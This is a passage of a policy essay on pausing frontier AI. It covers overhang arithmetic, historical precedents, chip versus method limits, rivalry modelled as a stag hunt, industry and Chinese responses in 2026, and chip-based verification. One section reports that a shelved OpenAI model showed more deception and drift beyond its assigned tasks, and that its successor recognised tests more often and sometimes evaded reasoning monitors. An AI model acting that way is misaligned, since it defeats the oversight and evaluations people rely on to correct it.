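If chips improve by a factor of *g* = 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of *a* = 6, a three-year pause allows a jump of up to (1.4 × 6)³, or about 590 times. If algorithmic research stops too, only the chips improve, and the jump is about 2.7 times. If chips stop improving but research on methods continues, it is 216 times. Nearly all of the jump in this example therefore comes from methods, which a ban on large training runs doesn't directly restrict.

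The figure of 1.4 is close to the rate of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts that trend at 32-fold over ten years, or 1.41 times a year. Chips designed for AI may improve faster than chips in general. If the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every year, the three-year figure would rise from 590 to about 1,700.

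These figures are upper bounds for a fixed budget. A company that had saved its money during the pause could buy a larger run. But chip makers would invest less if their biggest customers couldn't use new chips for training, which would shrink the overhang. Governments could also make the jump smaller by lifting the limit in stages. If a regulator let the largest run grow tenfold each year, developers would need nearly three years to use up a 590-fold overhang.

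Researchers would probably also find fewer improvements if they had less compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for research. If a pause cut that compute to a tenth and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would run at about 35% of its former speed. The yearly gain would shrink from sixfold to about 1.9-fold, and the three-year jump would shrink from 590-fold to about 18-fold. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict research compute. That would also take compute from safety researchers unless the rules exempted them.

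### How fast methods improve

The size of the jump depends heavily on *a*, so it matters how well researchers have measured it. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, covered 2012 to 2023. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew 2.8 times a year.

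The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's place on the scale depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

*capability = k × log(compute) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, because models in the same generation had the same training recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

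Ho and colleagues call this estimate highly uncertain, mainly because the three generations gave different values of *k*. The newest generation implied a 20-fold yearly gain, and the other two implied a four- or fivefold gain. The full range was from no gain to 50-fold. The table shows what different rates would mean for a three-year pause if chips improved by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Where the rate comes from | Largest jump after three years |
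|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 2.7 times |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of 2012–2023 | 25 times |
| 2.8 times | The 2024 study of the same years | About 60 times |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 590 times |
| 50 times | High end of their range | 343,000 times |

Capability rises much more slowly than compute, so a 590-fold increase raises capability by only about 1.07 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. That is about the difference between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, three years without a pause would have added 1.65 units. Even the largest jump in the worked example would therefore recover only about two-thirds of the lost progress, because companies normally also spend more on compute every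 year.

The uncertainty is smaller in these units too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add 0.1 to 0.5 units a year with no increase in training compute. Their central figure of 0.3 is a little over half the frontier's total pace. A cap on training compute would therefore slow AI progress considerably but not stop it, if methods kept improving at the usual rate.

All these estimates predate 2026, when progress appears to have sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

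This doesn't mean that methods were improving seven times as fast, since the loss also falls when a company trains with more compute. Mowshowitz gives other reasons for caution in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and partway through the period it changed how they divide text into units, which may have affected the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains after pretraining.

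Another explanation is that OpenAI had an overhang of its own. gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of research at once, and used computing power that was already available. It then needed only another five or six months to reach GPT-6.2 Astra. gw offers this as the explanation others should have to disprove, not as an established fact.

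If gw is right, developers can apply accumulated methods and spare compute within months, much as Belrose feared. But only one part of OpenAI's work had stalled. The company kept its staff and income, and its models kept improving through reinforcement learning. After an industry-wide pause, companies might be much less able to catch up.

### Whether methods would improve without larger training runs

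The worked example assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same rate while nobody could train a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt this. They took a small language model, removed its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Some features saved almost no compute, and the combined savings from all the features they tested were less than tenfold. The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same period.

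Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether some improvements matter more in larger ones. The most important one that did was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. In their small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its quantity of training data also mattered more at large scale. Together these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, counting each tenfold gain equally.

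If progress still works this way, a strict limit on compute would slow the development of new methods as well as training. Researchers wouldn't get the full benefit of some improvements, and they might never discover others, because a method that is excellent in a large model can look useless in a small one. If only the remaining 12% of progress continued during a pause, the sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 1.24-fold, and the jump after three years would be about fivefold instead of 590-fold.

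That is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards, so the 88% depends on a very long extrapolation. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which can be large even at small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they cut compute about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, at a scale that few proposed pauses would restrict.

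The level of the limit also matters, because a pause that forbids only training runs larger than today's biggest would still let companies experiment at that size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a similar situation, in which AI improves its own software while the amount of compute stays about the same. He argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to distort the result much. In his example, with invented figures, a company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold from better methods when it trains with three times as much compute as the year before, but only 2.5-fold when compute stays at the old level.

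A pause that only froze training at the present frontier would therefore leave much of the algorithmic overhang in place, while one that also cut the compute available for experiments would remove more of it. It would be hard to predict how much capabilities would jump after either kind of pause, because researchers would have ideas they had tried only on smaller models, and some of those might work far better in larger ones than anyone expected.

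### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives "No" as its short answer. The group looked for past cases in which something outside a technology interrupted its progress, its inputs kept improving, and it then caught up quickly. They searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technical progress and a database of 135 technologies, most with records of cost and production over time. They also looked at technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

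The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but stalled again before quite reaching the pre-war trend. AI Impacts adds that the record had little practical importance, so few people spent money on it. In a more important field, someone might have tried a jet engine earlier.

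Optical cables match the expected pattern even better, with a clear trend, a pause, and a burst of growth back to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because earlier generations of cable had generally needed one major change each, and the generation after the pause needed three that worked only together. Progress in particle accelerators also stalled whenever engineers had got most of what they could from a design, and sped up again when someone invented a new one. If gw's account is right, OpenAI's burst of progress in 2026 resembles these cases more than the end of a ban.

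The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry improved a great deal in those years, so alcohol might have become much cheaper to produce once the ban ended. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

AI Impacts offers some tentative explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the following year under strict guidelines, parts of which remain. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and the people are slower to return. If the banned industry was a major customer for some input, makers of that input also lose a reason to improve it. AI is a major market for advanced chips, so chip progress would probably slow during a pause.

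This last explanation depends on what the pause covers. If companies could still sell existing models, they would keep buying chips to run them, and investors would have less reason to leave. A ban on large training runs might therefore produce a bigger overhang than the historical cases suggest.

The search is also weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. AI Impacts believes that governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely. If so, the records can contain few tests of what happens afterwards. AI may be unusual too, because a developer can often get a better model by running much the same training process on more chips, whereas a faster engine doesn't by itself make a faster car. *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that any close historical parallel exists.

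AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would most likely resume at its old rate or more slowly, though a jump is possible. The historical cases are evidence against a jump all the way back to the old trend line. They don't rule out a partial jump, which might still take a developer past the point where it knew how to keep its AI safe.

### When an overhang would make a pause harmful

*Cruxes for overhang* divides the disagreement into four considerations. One is whether a developer that resumes large training runs would catch up with where it would have been without the pause, or continue from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects something in between, and suggests imagining that someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is what matters and developers can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse,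 developers also need methods and experience that take time to acquire.

Whether capabilities jump also depends on how the restriction ends. If it stays in force and nobody evades it, it doesn't matter how much developers could gain without it. A sudden end is more dangerous, and could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. AI Impacts recommends planning the end in advance, either with a ceiling that rises gradually or with a requirement that large training runs pass safety tests. Carlsmith's staged restraint, with a safety standard at each step, fits this advice much better than the six-month pause in the 2023 letter.

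AI progress also drives further progress. New models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. Developers learn from each training run how to manage a larger one. A pause interrupts this process, which makes a complete catch-up less likely. However, AI assistance might help developers catch up faster than they could alone.

The remaining question is how much worse late, fast progress would be than steady progress. Some supporters of a pause accept that there would be an overhang but argue that it would only reduce the benefit of a pause, not eliminate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would become dangerous in two years without a pause, and that after a three-year pause developers would reach the same point in one year. Dangerous AI would then arrive after four years instead of two. Researchers would lose one year of working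 with increasingly strong models and gain three years of working with today's.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each kind of year is worth. Three more years with GPT-4 might have been worth little, but current models give researchers much more to study, so the three years would probably be worth more than the lost one. The exchange gets worse if developers catch up in a month, since researchers would then lose nearly all their time with the strongest models. Even then, dangerous AI would arrive a year later than without a pause.

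A pause long before AI is dangerous would achieve less. If danger were ten years away and developers caught up completely after three, the pause wouldn't delay the danger at all. It might also do little harm, because the jump would end well short of the dangerous range and progress could be steady from there. A jump does the most damage when it starts just below that range and ends inside it. That is also where Greenblatt and Larsen would have a company use most of its lead. A company pausing at that point would need a plan for resuming in small steps, and competitors might not give it time to follow one.

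### Limiting chips or limiting methods

A long slowdown can restrict chips, methods or both. AI 2040 would let countries keep building chips and data centres while governments held back new methods, so that capability rose mainly through added compute. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one participant proposed a rival, "Plan A*", which would keep many of AI 2040's other measures but severely restrict the supply of chips and let the shortage slow the development of new methods. He thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another comment listed it among about five plans that could compete with AI 2040's.

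The case for restricting chips is partly that inspectors can count physical objects such as chips, factories and circuit-printing machines. To show how hard it would be to police methods, one critic described an imaginary Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, and that the paper is too vague to reconstruct fully what the company did. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because of environmental concerns about a data centre. By the time it gets an answer from India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. No single step seems serious enough for a president to threaten war over. The critic doubted that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two through such policing, and expected it to benefit the countries most willing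 to bend the rules.

AI 2040 relies partly on its transparency rule to discourage research, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to publish. According to a commenter, one of its authors has since agreed that regulation would have to be the main deterrent. Patel and Han's results make the critic's story more believable, because they suggest that much progress comes from datasets, and a regulator would find it hard to distinguish work on datasets from ordinary product improvements.

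Gundlach and colleagues' research also supports Plan A*. If most improvements help only at large scale, a shortage of chips also slows progress on methods, and governments wouldn't need to judge which papers were dangerous. AI Impacts points out that making compute more expensive doesn't create an overhang the way a cap on its use does, because no unused chips pile up. If Plan A* ended suddenly, developers would have better methods but would still have to build the chips, and perhaps the factories, to use them at full scale.

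A sudden end to AI 2040's deal could be worse. Developers would have an enormous amount of compute to search for the methods that governments had been holding back, and they could immediately apply each discovery to all of it. One commenter pointed out that a simple breakthrough would therefore have much more effect than in a world where methods had advanced and chips were scarce. Strictly speaking, developers wouldn't have a compute overhang, because they would already be using their chips.

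The AI 2040 design has the advantage while the deal lasts, because researchers get years of work with AI of roughly human ability. One reply to a proposal for dismantling the chip industry argued that a slow recovery after a deal collapses is worth less if nobody has used the deal to develop AI and put it to work. Plan A* would allow some of this, but researchers would have fewer chips and so could run fewer copies of any AI they had. It also carries more risk from hidden chips, since a covert project could do more with each one as methods improved.

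A government that expected its agreement to break down within a few years would have good reason to limit chips, so that developers would have fewer of them when it did. One that trusted the agreement to last a decade could gain more from AI 2040's approach, as long as regulators could hold back methods, which nobody has shown they can do. Chip limits are easier to check, though they also need the cooperation of the countries that make and buy the chips.

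## Whether rivals would keep going

A limit on chips, methods or training runs binds only the developers who accept it or whose governments impose it. *Defection* means continuing development while others hold back. A country or company can defect by never joining an agreement or by leaving it later. Carlsmith mentions a change of political leadership as one reason a country might leave. A member could also break the agreement secretly, and inspectors would have to detect the violation.

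A country that leaves a pause halfway through may do more damage than one that openly refuses to join. The others can take account of a refusal before they stop. By the time a member leaves, they may have moved their engineers to other work, while the country that leaves can use whatever chips and methods have built up in the meantime.

If a rival defects, a pause can turn out worse than the handoff it was meant to prevent. Suppose the most careful developer stops just before its AI can take over alignment research, and a rival with a much smaller safety team carries on. A few months later the rival reaches the same point and puts its own AI in charge after less testing, which makes its handoff riskier than the one the careful developer avoided.

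### The game between two rivals

People often describe an AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. A government puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if its own country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is between those each country would have created alone.

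Putting values on these outcomes shows what the government's choice depends on. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by its own country 1, and the shared outcome *m*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*. Holding back is therefore better when

*0.9m > 0.5, or m > 0.56 (approximately)*

The table illustrates this with invented values. The government values a world led by its rival at 0.2 and the shared outcome at 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first.

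| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Government rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | average of 0.50 and 0.08 = 0.29 |

If the rival rushes, the government does better by rushing too (0.29 versus 0.08). But if the rival holds back, the government does better by holding back, even without a treaty that punishes rushing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the other gets nothing. Neither wants to leave as long as he believes the other will stay.

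In this example, the government should hold back only if it is at least 84% confident that its rival will too, because it loses only 0.04 by rushing if the rival holds back, but 0.21 by holding back if the rival rushes. The required confidence falls if the two countries mind each other's leadership less. If the government values a world led by its rival at 0.6 and the shared outcome at 0.8, 37% is enough. Greater hostility raises the required confidence. If the government values a world led by its rival below about 0.11, and the shared outcome still halfway between that and a world it leads itself, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game really is a prisoner's dilemma.

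Carlsmith raises the more hopeful possibility that if both countries build superintelligence, each may have its own chance of losing control, and the world would have to survive both risks. If those risks were independent, at 50% and 60%, its chance of survival would be 20%. A government that valued a world led by its rival at 0.6 would then do better to hold back even if the rival rushed.

All of this assumes that both sides believe in the danger, and one side's disbelief is enough to make both race. Suppose the rival's leaders think superintelligence carries no risk of extinction but otherwise have the same preferences as the government in the table. They value rushing alone at 1 and restraint by both at 0.6, so they rush. They also value an open race at 0.6, because they have an even chance of winning it, so they gain nothing from an agreement. The other government sees this and rushes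 too, although it knows the danger.

Donald Trump has sometimes talked like such a player. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Carlsmith warns that expecting the worst of a rival can bring it about, because a government that is sure the other side will defect has no reason to try cooperating.

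### What one company can do alone

Companies face a similar choice, and the two ways of holding back alone affect the eventual handoff very differently. A company that uses up its lead is still the first to reach the point where it can hand alignment work to AI, and it is better prepared when it does. In Carlsmith's example, it would be trying to reduce the 50% without letting the 60% apply.

But the pause can last only as long as the lead. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races ahead, even to gain a lead they can later use for safety, nobody may gain much of a lead. Several careful companies could speed up the whole field this way and each end up with a lead of a few weeks.

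A company that drops out leaves the handoff to someone else. In the example, that raises the risk of extinction from 50% to 60% if the rival is the only other contender. The company could make up for this by moving its staff to safety research and giving away the results, but only if the results cut the rival's risk by more than ten percentage points. The rival would also have to use the results, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it would.

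Carlsmith gives other reasons for a company to drop out. Doing so might slightly reduce the pressure on others to race. The company might also want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would, or it might refuse to risk destroying humanity even if it expects someone else to take the same risk.

Individuals can also drop out, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his complaint that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.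 People who hold that view and keep building acknowledge the risk, but they behave like the government in the right-hand column of the table, which rushes because it expects its rival to.

### What the companies did after Amodei's essay

If rivals race mainly because they expect each other to, a public offer to slow down should have some effect. Amodei made one on 12 September 2026, when he published his three-step plan. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote an hour later that Amodei was right, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. In the other replies Mok reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed working through. Hassabis also pointed to Google's own proposal for an industry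 standards body. Mok's account of the day includes no reply from Meta.

Mok found the messages so quick and alike that they almost seemed coordinated, and he noted that these men also had financial and political reasons for what they said. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, was even more sceptical, suggesting that a race to spend billions on the largest models may not be a good sales pitch. The offers may still be worth something, because a company that saves money by slowing down is easier to hold to its word than one acting on principle alone, at least until racing becomes profitable again.

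OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The model had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble staying within its assigned tasks. Altman also put off taking OpenAI public, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

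The pause in releases was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Shelving one model protected the public from it but didn't stop OpenAI from training the next one.

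The delay also seems to have done OpenAI little harm. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the November model second. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants companies to hold back even if their rivals don't, since a developer can evidently miss a release and remain near the front. It is weaker evidence that a developer could do so after a pause of six months or a year.

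Anthropic went further by putting off its next training run and delaying the use of new models in capability research. But it too introduced a much stronger model in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, compared with about 21% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5.

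Other companies showed few signs of slowing. Meta announced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), a month after Amodei's essay, and Google had released its Gemini 4 models by late October. Musk had agreed with Amodei in September. On 10 November he admitted that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

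Companies had begun training some of these models before September, so the releases can't show what each company decided after reading the essay. Musk's prediction is better evidence, because it was about what his company meant to do next. So far, nearly all the companies have praised a joint slowdown while continuing to develop AI. They may be in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep going regardless and can praise a slowdown without committing to one. Only the offer of an agreement binding all of them would show which, and by early December nobody had made one.

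### The White House accord and the Paris Call

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord is the closest thing the American companies have to a common agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a single page that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

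Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. It mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. According to Basu, Trump promised that day not to "stifle" the technology.

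The White House has since given the six companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These requirements don't limit how fast a company may improve its models, but they could make a later limit easier to agree on. Amodei wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

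Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

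Google and Meta signed a voluntary document in Washington but did not sign the Paris Call, which was also voluntary. Their absence matters less than the two governments' absence. Even a strict version of the Paris Call would have left the main rivals free to continue.

### What China said

In his essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down and the American government to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China. Chinese officials responded mostly to the second request. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

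The state-run newspaper Global Times published a longer reply with comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, called the plan hostile and objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

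These objections follow from the same arithmetic as the table. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without giving up America's lead in AI. A Chinese government that held back would therefore be choosing a slower race that it expected to lose, rather than the shared outcome halfway between the two countries' preferences. If it valued that slower race at 0.4, holding back would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to it, less than the 0.5 it could get by rushing. Export controls favor holding back because they make rushing harder for China, but a country that holds back because it lacks chips will stop holding back when it has them.

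Speaking to ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting Chinese access to computing power. An expert interviewed for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

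China's government hasn't dismissed the danger. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for AI governance. Trump hosted Xi on a state visit in September, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't commit either side to slowing down, but it would give both some practice in believing each other's reports, and they need that trust to cooperate in a stag hunt.

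### How far behind the Chinese models are

A careful American developer can use its lead to slow down only until a rival catches up, and that rival may be a Chinese company. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. In early December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

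This gap may differ from the actual gap between the two countries' best models. Alibaba claimed in November that its Qwen4-Max rivalled the leading American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but it did not release the model's weights. American companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Comparing public models may therefore overstate or understate the lead, and a developer relying on a six-month lead, for example, could have only two months.

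Some of China's progress may depend on American companies. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to *distil* American models, that is, to train their own systems on the outputs of stronger ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese developers do rely heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, as Greenblatt and Larsen suggest.

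Open weights make defection from a pause harder to undo. A government can order a company to stop offering a model over the internet, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users of Chinese models and warned that removing the models later would take years. If American developers stopped improving their products, some of their customers would already be familiar with Chinese alternatives.

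Moonshot has nevertheless shown some restraint. It removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Even so, the new model was far more capable of attacks than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot limited one ability without slowing its overall development, much as OpenAI did when it shelved a model and trained another.

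### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

Amodei is concerned about how a rival that kept going would use its AI, as well as how safe that AI would be. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he had argued this before the debate about pacing began. In a January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarised, he warned that autocratic states could use powerful AI for repression, and said that democracies had to move fast enough to stay ahead of them and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

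The argument is stronger if the handoff succeeds. Greenblatt wants the AI that takes over alignment to follow the orders of a chosen group of people. If that group were the leaders of a dictatorship, good alignment would make the AI more useful to them. It could watch every citizen, replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and keep the regime in power for as long as the AI kept running. Most of the alignment research that a pause is meant to produce would not prevent this, and some of it would help bring it about.

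SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's January estimate that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. On that view, if the United States paused alone, it would lose its temporary advantage, and China would have the chips by the time development resumed.

Amodei rejected a pause in November partly out of concern that rivals would keep going. By 7 December he was willing to support one if it was global and verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), though he still warned against delays by the United States alone.

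In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also matter. He also asks how China would react to an American attempt to gain an overwhelming advantage.

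Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it did become powerful enough to outweigh all those other things. The argument about authoritarian states holds only if AI is powerful enough to determine who rules the world and obedient enough that its owners do the ruling. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% can't count on that obedience.

Mowshowitz answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports several bills in Congress to tighten controls on chips. Amodei makes the same argument. The argument works well for delays shorter than the American lead, and it is hard to reconcile with the fear that a few months of caution would decide the future in China's favor. The lead in chips may be years, but the lead in models is much shorter, and a pause would use that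 up first.

A government that thought Chinese leadership hardly better than extinction would have good reason to rush if China was rushing. It would need a further reason to refuse if China offered to hold back, since the shared outcome would also keep China from leading. In the game, with a world led by China valued at zero and the shared outcome at 0.5, rushing alone is worth 0.50 and mutual restraint 0.45. Slightly more pessimism about alignment would reverse that order. If the risk from being first were 60% instead of 50%, rushing alone would be worth only 0.40.

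Carlsmith takes the concern more seriously than most supporters of a pause do. He says restraint could do more harm than good, for example by giving ground to authoritarian regimes or concentrating power in whoever enforces it. He also describes a middle course that Amodei proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies uses rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a common system. The more the coalition relied on pressure, such as cyberattacks on a rival's projects, the greater the risk of war between major powers. Xiang's complaint suggests how Beijing would see such a coalition, whose milder tools include export controls.

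## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

In a stag hunt, a government should hold back only if it is confident its rival is doing the same. Few governments would take a rival's word, so plans for an international pause rely on inspectors. What inspectors could find depends on which parts of AI development are hard to hide.

### Why enforcement starts with chips

Chips are easier to monitor than methods and data, which fit on a disk, or researchers, who can work almost anywhere. A frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the halt that MIRI wants, and the treaty relies on this bottleneck. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about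 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its factories can run the process used for most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still watch most of the world's production at a handful of sites.

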